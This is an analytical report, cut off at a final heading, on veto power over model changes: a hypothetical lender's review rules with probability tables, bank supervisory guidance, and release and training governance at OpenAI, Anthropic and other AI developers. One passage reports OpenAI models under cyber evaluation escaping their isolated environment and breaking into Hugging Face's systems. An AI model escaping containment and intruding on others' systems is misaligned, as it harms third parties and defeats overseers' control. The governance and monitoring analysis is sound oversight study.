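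The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) requires banks to set up a model oversight committee that is separate from their existing risk committees. Members need enough technical understanding to contribute to its decisions, and most must come from outside the business lines. If the business lines and risk management cannot agree, senior management must decide, take responsibility and give a clear reason. The board must ultimately approve material decisions about models.

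The committee must meet at least quarterly. If it met only that often, Friday's retraining could wait up to three months, so the lender would need a way to decide urgent changes between meetings. A committee also lets each member avoid blame for a bad decision. The central bank partly addresses this by making senior management accountable for settling disputes, but it doesn't require any one person to be accountable when the committee agrees.

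### Three vetoes or a majority vote

In the first section's example, one reviewer passed 90% of sound changes and 20% of harmful ones. Suppose the lender now has three such reviewers, who make mistakes independently. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares hierarchies, in which a project needs every reviewer's approval, with polyarchies, in which one approval is enough.

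If each reviewer passes a type of change with probability *p*, all three pass it with probability *p*³. At least two pass it with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), and at least one does with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³. Of the lender's 100 changes a year, 90 sound and 10 harmful, the following go live on average:

| Rule | Sound changes | Harmful changes |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer may approve | 89.9 (99.9%) | 4.9 (48.8%) |
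| Majority of three | 87.5 (97.2%) | 1.0 (10.4%) |
| Single reviewer | 81.0 (90%) | 2.0 (20%) |
| Each of three has a veto | 65.6 (72.9%) | 0.1 (0.8%) |

A majority vote stops more harmful changes and blocks fewer sound ones than a single reviewer does, but it takes three times as much reviewing. Giving each reviewer a veto stops nearly all the harmful changes but also blocks more than a quarter of the sound ones. Compared with a majority vote, it blocks about 21.9 more sound changes and stops 0.96 more harmful ones, so it is worthwhile only if a harmful change does at least about 23 times as much harm as a sound one does good.

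The two rules give different results only when two reviewers approve and one objects. This happens with about 21.9 sound changes and 0.96 harmful ones a year, so a lone objector is right only about one time in 24. If only one reviewer approves, the change is more likely to be harmful than sound. Requiring only one approval lets through 2.4 more sound changes and 3.8 more harmful ones than a majority vote. Majority voting is therefore the best of the three-reviewer rules if a harmful change does between about 0.6 and 23 times as much harm as a sound one does good.

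Other work also finds problems with the extremes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* treats the number of approvals a committee needs as something to optimise, along with its size and the cost of reviewing. *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures* finds that pure hierarchies and pure polyarchies are usually inefficient. A lender that gives everyone a general veto as a precaution may therefore lose a lot of efficiency.

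### Reviewers who share information or incentives

The calculation assumes that the reviewers make independent mistakes, but at most lenders all three would read the same validation report. If a fault is missing from the report, they will probably all miss it. Suppose that for half of the changes, all three follow the report and reach the same verdict, which is as reliable as a single reviewer's, and that they judge the other half independently. With three vetoes, about 1.04 harmful changes a year would then go live, 13 times as many as with full independence. The Federal Reserve guidance warns that models which rely on common data or assumptions can all fail at once, and the same applies to reviewers.

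Reviewers can also share an incentive. Suppose the head of lending replaces one of the three reviewers and always votes for release. A majority then needs only one more vote, so 3.6 harmful changes go live each year instead of about 1. With a second such member, every change passes. The rule in the United Arab Emirates prevents such a majority by limiting business members to a minority. If each member has a veto instead, the other two can still block a change that the head of lending approves, so only 0.4 harmful changes go live each year.

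The head of lending might not vote so automatically, but US supervisors have described the tendency. The FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a copy of guidance first issued in 2011, observes that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them. They also tend to focus on the parts of a model that affect their own performance or pay. Their questions are therefore useful but a poor substitute for an independent review.

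Reviewers who are blamed only for harmful changes that go live may become too cautious, and giving each of them a veto can block many sound changes. If three reviewers each independently approved 80% of sound changes, about 46 of 90 would pass with three vetoes, compared with about 81 under a majority vote.

### When only one reviewer can see the fault

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, all reviewers judge whether a project is good. The lender's reviewers check for different problems. The validator looks for statistical faults, compliance staff look for legal ones, and security staff look for ways to attack the system. A lawyer who finds that the lender can no longer explain to applicants why it refused them should not be outvoted by two people who have not examined the question.

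Suppose each harmful change has one fault that only the relevant specialist can see. The specialist misses it 20% of the time. The other two reviewers cannot see it, so they treat the change like a sound one. Because everyone now checks a narrower question, suppose that each reviewer wrongly objects to only 3% of sound changes. The expected results for a year are:

| Rule | Sound changes that go live | Harmful changes that go live |
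|---|---|---|
| Majority of three specialists | 89.8 | 9.5 |
| Each specialist has a veto | 82.1 | 1.9 |

The majority vote now passes almost every harmful change because the two reviewers who can't see the fault outvote the one who can. Compared with the majority vote, vetoes stop about 7.6 more harmful changes but also block about 7.6 more sound ones. They are therefore worthwhile if the harm from a harmful change exceeds the benefit of a sound one. The harm no longer has to be 23 times the benefit.

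Real changes fall between these two examples, since a strange pattern of refusals might alarm both the validator and a lawyer. But the comparison supports giving specialists a veto on matters only they can judge. When several people have examined the same evidence and disagree, a vote is usually better.

### How formal authority affects effort

A reviewer with a veto also has more reason to investigate. Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority helps explain why. As before, *E* is the chance that the boss is informed and *e* is the chance that the subordinate is. The subordinate gains *b* from their favourite project but only *β·b* from the boss's, where *β* is less than 1.

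If the boss has formal authority, the subordinate's proposal matters only when the boss is uninformed, so the subordinate expects, before the cost of the effort,

*E·β·b* + (1 − *E*)·*e·b*

If the subordinate has formal authority, the boss's idea matters only when the subordinate is uninformed, and the subordinate expects

*e·b* + (1 − *e*)·*E·β·b*

Raising *e* is therefore worth (1 − *E*)·*b* per unit when the boss decides, and (1 − *β·E*)·*b* when the subordinate does. If *E* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.6, these are 0.5*b* and 0.7*b*, so the right to decide makes the subordinate's extra effort 40% more valuable.

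The boss gains from the subordinate's extra effort but loses control. Suppose the subordinate's effort, *e*, rises from 0.5 to 0.7 with the right to decide, while the boss's effort stays the same. The boss does better by delegating only if the subordinate's preferred option is worth at least 78% as much to the boss as the boss's own. Aghion and Tirole also let the boss's effort change, which this calculation leaves out.

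The effect on effort probably carries over to validators, though the figures do not carry over directly because a validator assesses proposals instead of choosing projects. If the chief risk officer rejects most objections, the validator has little reason to spend a week obtaining the broker's old repayment records. But a validator who only advises may have considerable real authority if the chief risk officer cannot follow the statistics and always accepts the advice. A policy that specifies only formal rights cannot guarantee that the validator will make the effort or have the influence.

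### US supervisors move away from explicit authority

US bank supervisors have changed their advice on how much of this authority to put in writing. The 2011 guidance, known as SR 11-7, came from the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. Its replacement, SR 26-2, is the guidance that all three agencies issued in April 2026. The main differences for a validator are:

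| Question | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can limit a model's use? | Control staff should have the authority to restrict it | Names nobody with this authority |
| Where does a critic's influence come from? | Explicit authority, stature and support from senior management | Organisational standing and influence |
| What happens to a seriously deficient model? | The bank should bar or tightly limit its use until it is repaired, and reject it if repair is impossible | The bank generally considers adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
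| How important is organisational structure? | Separate reporting lines can support independence, but actions and outcomes are the test | The rigour of the review matters more than the structure |

The two texts differ less on structure than on authority. Even in 2011, the supervisors did not require separate reporting lines. The FDIC text suggests looking for cases in which validation led a bank to change a model or its use. It also says that validators should have explicit authority to challenge developers and escalate problems, and it distinguishes them from the control staff who can restrict a model. A bank could therefore have followed SR 11-7 without giving its validator a veto, as long as someone in risk control could limit the model's use.

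SR 26-2 still calls for critics to have enough standing "to effect any change", but it doesn't cover what happens when an executive refuses to make one. It also isn't a binding rule that a validator can cite. The FDIC's version of the 2011 text generally applied to banks with at least $1 billion in assets, while the new guidance is mainly for those with over $30 billion. Under a footnote to SR 26-2, supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

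Supporters of the change argue that the old text had become too rigid. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises financial institutions, reports that many people considered it overly prescriptive yet unclear in important areas, and that examiners had long treated it as if it had the force of law. A small bank might then pay for a separate validation department, with no guarantee that anybody would listen to it, when one capable outside reviewer would find more faults.

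Critics can point out that even under the old guidance, warnings inside banks rarely led to urgent action without a regulator, as the Risk.net column *The loneliness of the model risk manager* reported. *The loneliness of the model risk manager* also describes a split within large US banks, whose model risk managers were alarmed when the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group, advocated scrapping SR 11-7. If executives respond mainly to regulators, guidance that no longer brings supervisory criticism leaves validators with less leverage. A validator whose influence depends on standing may also lose that influence by objecting to a popular project.

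Little evidence supports either argument. Davis Polk serves the industry that wanted fewer requirements, and the status of the column's sources depends partly on strict guidance. The replacement is also too recent to show whether validators have lost influence.

SR 26-2 leaves another gap by excluding generative and agentic AI. It says that a bank's own governance should determine the controls for tools outside its scope, so a lender will have to write its own rule on who may stop a chatbot from advising borrowers. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models and promised a request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), a note from the consultancy CRA, still described the request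 as planned.

The new guidance does not prevent a bank from keeping the validator's old authority to stop a change. The bank can write this authority into its policy at little cost, without setting up a separate department, so that the validator does not have to establish it during a dispute.

### Veto power as a basic tool of AI governance

In *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue for explicit vetoes over military uses of AI. They say that researchers and universities produce many ethics statements and impact assessments but lack the authority to stop harmful uses of their work. They call institutional veto power a "governance primitive", or basic building block, and define it as formal authority to halt the use or distribution of research when there is a credible risk that someone will turn it into a weapon.

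They give three reasons why ethical review without a veto fails. When many people handle a decision, each can blame the others. An institution that refuses military money loses ground to competitors that accept it. And people can write an assessment instead of changing the decision. At the lender, the equivalent would be filing a long validation report without acting on it.

Their appendix represents the first problem with a simple model. If *n* people or organisations share responsibility, and *α* measures how well each coordinates with the rest, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is

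*ρ* = *α*ⁿ⁻¹ / *n*

With the default values *α* = 0.95 and *n* = 6, this is about 13%. If there is a binding veto, the model sets *ρ* to 100%.

The increase is an assumption, so the model cannot be evidence that vetoes work. The model also assumes that whoever has the veto notices the danger and uses it, but the lender's overloaded reviewer in the first section had a formal veto and still let through 6 of 10 harmful changes. It leaves out harmless projects that a veto would stop by mistake. Both simplifications favour the veto, and the second matters because the number of sound changes lost can decide which rule is best, as the earlier calculations show.

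Another difficulty is that the model assumes a veto restrains all competitors equally, when a contract that one university refuses might go to another. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that funders could make grants conditional on enforceable safeguards, which would bind many institutions at once. That would help only where the funders agree, and a developer with its own money could ignore the conditions.

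The precedents that Sahoo and colleagues cite have mixed records. US ethics boards can stop medical research on people before it begins, but they consider only the risks to participants, and their own institutions may influence them. International nuclear inspectors can refuse to certify that a country has complied with its obligations, but they depend on the UN Security Council to impose sanctions. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown from five to nine since the non-proliferation treaty took effect, though Sahoo and colleagues note that some models had predicted more than 20 by the 1980s.

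They also recognise that hostile groups could capture a veto, so they propose that reviewers use it only for reasons defined in advance, that they decide collectively, and that the people affected can appeal. Institutions would also have to protect reviewers from retaliation. The lender already lists the grounds for a veto and allows appeals, but an executive could still cut a validator's bonus over an unwelcome decision. Requiring the board's consent to dismiss the validator or cut their pay would make such retaliation harder.

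The most contentious proposal would give binding authority to the communities that a system might harm. For the lender, these would include applicants whom a bad model wrongly refuses, who have a more direct interest in preventing that error than any internal reviewer. But their representative would need confidential data and statistical help to judge a new version, and might not speak for all applicants if they disagree. The lender could instead let a consumer group require compliance staff to investigate a suspected unfair effect. This would give applicants a way to start a review but not to block a change.

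### An allocation for the lender

The lender's reviewers look for different faults, so a general vote would let people outvote a specialist on something they have not examined. Letting every reviewer veto any change would stop too many sound changes. The allocation below therefore gives each specialist a veto on their own subject and leaves the remaining judgement to one accountable executive.

| Role | Rights over a change | Limits on those rights |
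|---|---|---|
| Builders | Propose a tier and prepare the evidence | May not validate or approve their own change |
| Head of lending | Proposes the change, answers for how the lender uses the model, and may appeal against a block or request an override | Has no vote on approval and no influence over the validator's pay |
| Validator | Has a veto for failed validation, unacceptable behaviour, use beyond the approved purpose or missing evidence; may move a change up a tier | Must cite one of these grounds; reports to the chief risk officer but may go directly to the board |
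| Specialist testers | May hold a change for a week; have a veto for unacceptable behaviour | Need reproducible examples to keep the change blocked after the week |
| Compliance staff | Have a veto for a legal breach, or for a new use that raises a legal question; may return live scoring to the previous version if they suspect a breach | May not block a change for commercial reasons; the chief risk officer reviews a return to the old version by the next working day |
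| Security staff | Have a veto for a security weakness | Must show a working attack or a credible route for one |
| Chief risk officer | Signs changes that need full approval once no block remains; decides requests for overrides | May not authorise a legal breach; receives no bonus tied to loan volume |
| Board | Approves this allocation; must consent before anyone dismisses the validator or cuts their pay | Does not vote on individual changes |
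| Internal audit | Examines whether staff follow the allocation | Has no veto |

A smaller lender could give one person several of these roles. The CBUAE permits this for most roles in a model's lifecycle but requires validation to be independent of the others. If only one person at the lender understands the model, that person can build it and an outside reviewer can validate it.

Suppose that on Friday compliance and security staff find nothing wrong with the retrained version. A majority vote would let it go live on Monday, even though neither group has examined the repayment data. Under this allocation, the validator's objection alone would stop it. The head of lending could then have the builders look for more of the broker's records, appeal, or ask the chief risk officer for an override.

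## Who can stop a model at the leading AI developers

At the hypothetical lender, the validator can keep Friday's retrained model out of use by objecting to it. At OpenAI, the people who do comparable work can only advise the chief executive, who decides whether to release a model. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can then stop the release. Anthropic's outside overseers have no published power to stop a release, but they choose most of the company's directors.

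### From test results to a decision at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) governs releases that might cause *severe harm*, which OpenAI defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or doing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks whether a model can help make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. Each of these three capabilities has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" significantly increases an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" could create a new kind of danger, so it also needs safeguards during development.

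A release goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests of the three capabilities and compile the results in a Capabilities Report.
2. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company, judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. It can ask for a deeper study first, such as tests by outside experts.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report on how the harm could happen, how well the planned protections work and how much risk remains.
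4. The group recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate and proposes better ones.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The Safety Advisory Group has no veto. Under the framework it cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can decide without waiting for its advice. The chief executive or a delegate also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair. A count of overrides would not show how often the chief executive ignores the group's advice, just as it would not show how often the approver at a British bank rejects its validators' recommendations.

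The group has some influence. It decides whether the framework covers a doubtful case, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation. A chief executive who ignored a warning might therefore have to explain the decision to them.

Many faults do not trigger this process. The update that made GPT-4o flatter its users would not have done so, because flattery is not one of the three capabilities the framework covers. OpenAI later promised to block launches over bad model behaviour, but that promise is separate from the framework.

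OpenAI was still using the April 2025 framework on 1 September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra (released as GPT-6 Astra) was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI promises in the framework to review it at least once a year. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, points out that the text predates the restructuring and so doesn't reflect the company's two boards.

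### The committee that can halt a release

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In a memorandum that records OpenAI's commitments, the California Attorney General (2025) agreed not to object to the restructuring. Paragraphs 8 to 11 of the memorandum concern who can stop a model.

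Under paragraph 8, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. Under paragraph 9, the Safety and Security Committee stays in the nonprofit and is to have an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the two organisations. Paragraph 10 requires the committee's chair to sit on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's. The chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and receives the information the company's directors regularly get.

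Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safeguards or halt a release even if the model is within the risk thresholds. The committee can therefore act on its own judgement when the tests have missed something, without having to cite a reason from a list. It would be dangerous to give that freedom to a reviewer who sees every change, but it seems reasonable for a committee that rarely intervenes.

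A change that nobody acts on goes ahead under a power to halt but waits under an approval right. Suppose the lender's board had a committee with time to read only 20 of the 100 changes proposed each year. The other 80 would go live unread if the committee could only halt changes, but would wait if every change needed its approval. OpenAI's committee has the power to halt, but the extent of its approval right is less clear because the contract is not public. Not For Private Gain also notes that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security", which determines what the committee may approve or refuse.

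The memorandum gives the chief executive no power to override a halt. The nonprofit's board might be able to undo one, since the committee's authority comes from a written decision the board made in September 2024. The board would have to notify the attorney general before materially changing that authority, but would not need permission. The memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it.

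Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, obtained similar commitments. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), they include the committee's power to halt releases and a requirement that, starting no later than October 2026, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including the committee's chair, stay off the company's board.

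### Two requests for delay

The committee's chair, computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". Its requests for more information had also held up other releases. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the testimony, adds that Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

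Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases, and even the company's critics found it encouraging. But Kolter chairs the committee, so he has an interest in describing it as effective, and nobody has published when the delays happened, how long they lasted or what prompted them. The lack of pushback could mean that management respects the committee, or that the committee asked only for delays that management could easily accept. It doesn't show what would happen if the committee refused a model that the chief executive badly wanted to release.

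Critics doubt that the committee would refuse, partly because the two boards overlap. In early September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who did not also serve on the company's board, so the others had to protect the mission in one role while helping to run a business in the other. Two newer directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. In *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the tax law scholar Ellen Aprill says that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

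OpenAI requires directors who serve on both the nonprofit's and the company's boards to take annual training on their separate duties, and on safety they may consider only the mission. The nonprofit also appointed the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano as a director in September 2026. Because he attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, the nonprofit now has two directors who serve it alone, as both states required. They are still a minority of its board, unlike the outside members of a bank's model committee in the United Arab Emirates.

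The committee's members are also part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company, although the nonprofit has hired staff to make grants. Without independent information, the committee could keep its formal authority while the people who write the reports it relies on gain the real authority.

The committee has the right to ask for help. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the company to provide, without charge, the employees and technology that the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore assign technical staff to the committee, and OpenAI could answer this criticism by publishing how many people work for the committee.

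It is also disputed whether OpenAI still has the team that produces the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. If the newspaper was right, both the advisory group and the committee may have to rely on assessments from people with other priorities.

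### Anthropic's trust chooses the directors

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and its shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trustees can appoint and remove four of the company's seven directors. According to Stokel-Walker, who studied the prospectus for the share sale, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors.

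The prospectus is much less clear about who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to defer to the board on that question. He also called the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character" of the trustees, some of whom the founders helped select.

Anthropic sets out its rules on catastrophic risk in its Responsible Scaling Policy. Version 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, gave decisions on releases to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before a release. The officer had a veto if both had to agree, but was only an adviser if the chief executive's view prevailed in a dispute. In October 2024 Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science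 officer, so the person checking the models also had a leading part in building them.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, so the officer's powers may have changed. Later revisions gave the trust more access to information. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), since April the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's risk reports. It must also approve Anthropic's choice of outside reviewers, and it receives regular briefings. These powers help the trustees learn about dangers but don't allow them to block a release.

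To stop a model against the chief executive's wishes, the trustees would have to persuade the board to intervene. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace four of them, and the new majority could instruct or dismiss the chief executive. The model could be released before this process finished. The trustees may also hesitate to take such a drastic step over a disagreement about one model.

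In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had dismissed him then left the board. An independent review attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety, so it wasn't a test of a safety veto. But it shows that the legal right to remove a chief executive may have little effect if staff and investors refuse to accept its use.

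OpenAI's committee can halt a single release, but most members of the board it belongs to also run the business. Anthropic's trustees are more clearly separate from the business, but they can stop a model only indirectly.

| Person or body | Part in a release decision |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Advises |
| OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Decides, and so can block |
| Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit | Can block the release or require safeguards first |
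| Board of OpenAI's nonprofit | Appoints and removes the company's directors |
| California's attorney general | Must be informed before the committee's authority materially changes |
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Decided under version 2.2 of the policy |
| Anthropic's board | Can instruct or replace the chief executive, but the prospectus doesn't clearly give it the final say on releases |
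| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoints and removes four of seven directors, receives briefings and can request outside reviews |
| Anthropic's founders | Control the vote on the other three directors |

Anthropic has delayed training and releasing models without the trust having to replace anyone. On 30 November 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

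Anthropic could pause without its policy requiring it, because the text has stated explicitly since April that the company may stop development whenever it considers that appropriate. The decision is evidence that a newly listed company can accept a delay for safety. It provides little evidence about the trust's power, since the chief executive, Amodei, supported the pause. A release that Amodei wanted and the trustees opposed would be a harder test of that power.

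### Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta leave the decision to people inside the company. The table describes the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and the February 2025 versions of Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*. Later revisions may have changed the details.

| Developer | Who approves a release | Rules that apply before release |
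|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | An internal governance body, which must find the safety case adequate if the model has reached a critical capability level | Some models also need a safety case before large-scale internal use |
| Microsoft | The executives responsible for AI governance, or their delegates | The company pauses development if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk |
| Meta | A leadership team, after specialists have reviewed the remaining risk | The company stops development if the risk is "critical" |

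A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's rule puts the burden of proof on the developers, since the release waits until a reviewer accepts their safety case. But the reviewers work for the company that wants to release the model. None of these frameworks gives an outside body like OpenAI's committee the right to stop a release, although each company's board has its ordinary power to overrule executives.

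### Training and internal use

A model can do harm before anyone proposes to release it. In 2026, while OpenAI was testing some of its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, the models got out of their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the evaluation. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to Not For Private Gain. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed this kind of testing three days later. OpenAI took about a week after the intrusion to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had made the attack public.

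*Not For Private Gain* argues that OpenAI could have foreseen and avoided the intrusion. The repeated warnings and OpenAI's admission that one of its main monitoring systems was not running on these tests support this. But the judgement is made with hindsight, and judging the June advice fairly would also require knowing how many similar warnings had turned out to be harmless.

A veto over releases gave nobody a reason to review that decision, because the company was not releasing anything. It is not publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee had heard about the earlier problems. OpenAI has said the committee is overseeing the investigation. The memorandum covers safety in "model development and deployment", so the committee may have had authority over the tests too, but it could hardly use that authority if nobody told it what was happening.

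The lender could have the same gap. Suppose that 4 of its 10 harmful changes each year cause their harm during testing, for example because the builders copy applicants' records to an insecure server. A validator who catches 80% of harmful changes, but reviews them only just before they go live, would prevent the harm from 80% of the other 6, or 4.8. If the validator also had authority over testing, they could prevent the harm from 8 of the 10.

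### OpenAI's new rules for stopping work

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, after the intrusion, describes a monitoring system that sends its most urgent alerts to the safety, security and research teams. Under the new rule, these teams are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. In June, by contrast, staff had let the evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it.

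The rule will also cause unnecessary pauses. Suppose the lender adopted it and had 50 urgent alerts a year, of which 2 were real. If staff could dismiss 36 of the 48 false alerts within half an hour, they would pause work 14 times, and 12 of those pauses would be needless. The rule would be worthwhile if a real incident did more than six times as much harm as a needless pause. At a company whose models can break into other organisations' systems, a real incident probably would. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

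OpenAI also stopped some of its training. For two weeks, it suspended *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned run, which it restarted on 28 August. Other work stayed paused until staff could move it to more secure systems. These measures delayed the company's most important projects, so they are better evidence of a willingness to stop than a written policy alone, although they came after the intrusion.

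The Preparedness Framework has a stricter rule for models at the Critical threshold, requiring OpenAI to halt their further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. On 7 August the company determined that Astra might have reached that level, but the framework contained no safeguards for such a model. Some of Astra's training continued under new security controls. Compliance with the rule depends on whether those controls counted as adequate safeguards, and OpenAI was both writing that standard and deciding whether it had met it.

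Not For Private Gain describes the safeguards as improvised. OpenAI acknowledged that it needed to go beyond the existing framework and promised to revise that framework. The episode shows why the condition for lifting a block should be set before the block is imposed. Otherwise the people whose work has stopped can set the condition themselves, while under pressure to start again.

On 28 September, the day it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed a veto over training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a long-term aim.

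According to 卜's Chinese-language news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, OpenAI's guidelines have the training team write a safety case. A colleague from outside that work looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run. Training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

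On paper, this is a stronger check than the one on releases, where OpenAI's internal reviewers can only advise. Like the lender's three vetoes, it would stop some sound runs. The leaders may also miss the same fault because they will all read the same safety case. The dissenting report should help with this, provided its author can investigate independently and doesn't suffer for criticising a colleague's project.

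Some of the reviewers also have conflicting interests. A head of research wants training to continue, while the head of safety has more reason to object. Because each has a veto, the head of research can't outvote the head of safety. The report doesn't mention whether the chief executive can override a veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them. The Safety and Security Committee would have access to the safety cases, which could give it earlier warning than a report written just before release.

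By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treated research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages with different safeguards. During research, OpenAI focuses on isolating models. Before and during internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. Protection against misuse by large numbers of customers becomes important at external release.

In its November announcement, Anthropic also said that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model internally for research on improving AI capabilities. The delay gives staff time to find faults before the model influences its successors. A waiting period is not a veto, and it helps only if somebody can extend it when they find a problem.

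### What the law requires inside the company

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and to follow it. The framework must describe the company's internal governance and how it reviews risks before releasing a model or using one extensively inside the company. It must also address the danger that a model used internally could evade human oversight. Developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

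The law does not specify who must have a veto. A company could comply by giving every decision to its chief executive, as long as it described its process truthfully and followed it. The law mainly makes published commitments enforceable, since a developer that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty.

That gives companies a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It applies mainly to models the company has released, and to internal use only in some cases involving models that circumvent oversight. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases. Not For Private Gain considers it a watered-down version of that older framework. For instance, it contains no commitment to halt the development of a model that reaches the Critical threshold, and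 it says only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts.

OpenAI (2026) replies that the Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it handles the most serious risks, and that some of its practices go beyond the law. OpenAI may intend to keep the stricter promises even though the document it wrote to satisfy the law leaves them out. That weaker document is the better place to start for an outsider who wants to know what the company must do rather than what it plans to do.

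The Safety and Security Committee has only a limited role in changing that document. OpenAI's legal department manages the updates, and the company presents material ones to the committee "for oversight", which falls short of a clear right to reject them. If the committee can halt a model but cannot stop the company from weakening its published rules, it may end up objecting to a release that those rules allow. Paragraph 11 of the memorandum would still let it object.

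The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is more specific about responsibilities. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter commit to assigning four tasks concerning serious risks: overseeing how the company manages them, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing independent assurance. These roughly match the jobs of the lender's board, head of lending, validator and internal auditor. Developers also commit to giving the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, which critics say OpenAI's committee lacks.

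The code also covers more than release. A developer that signs it agrees to proceed with developing or using a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. But the developer makes that determination itself and may choose who approves it. As in California, developers are not required to give anyone independent of management the power to refuse.

For the EU code, OpenAI assigns oversight to the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides its models in Europe. A different company, OpenAI OpCo LLC, is responsible for complying with the California law. The Irish directors therefore oversee the risks of models that other parts of the group build, largely in California. They might be able to keep a model from European customers, but it is much less clear that they could stop OpenAI from training it or using it internally.

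## When and how a block may be overridden

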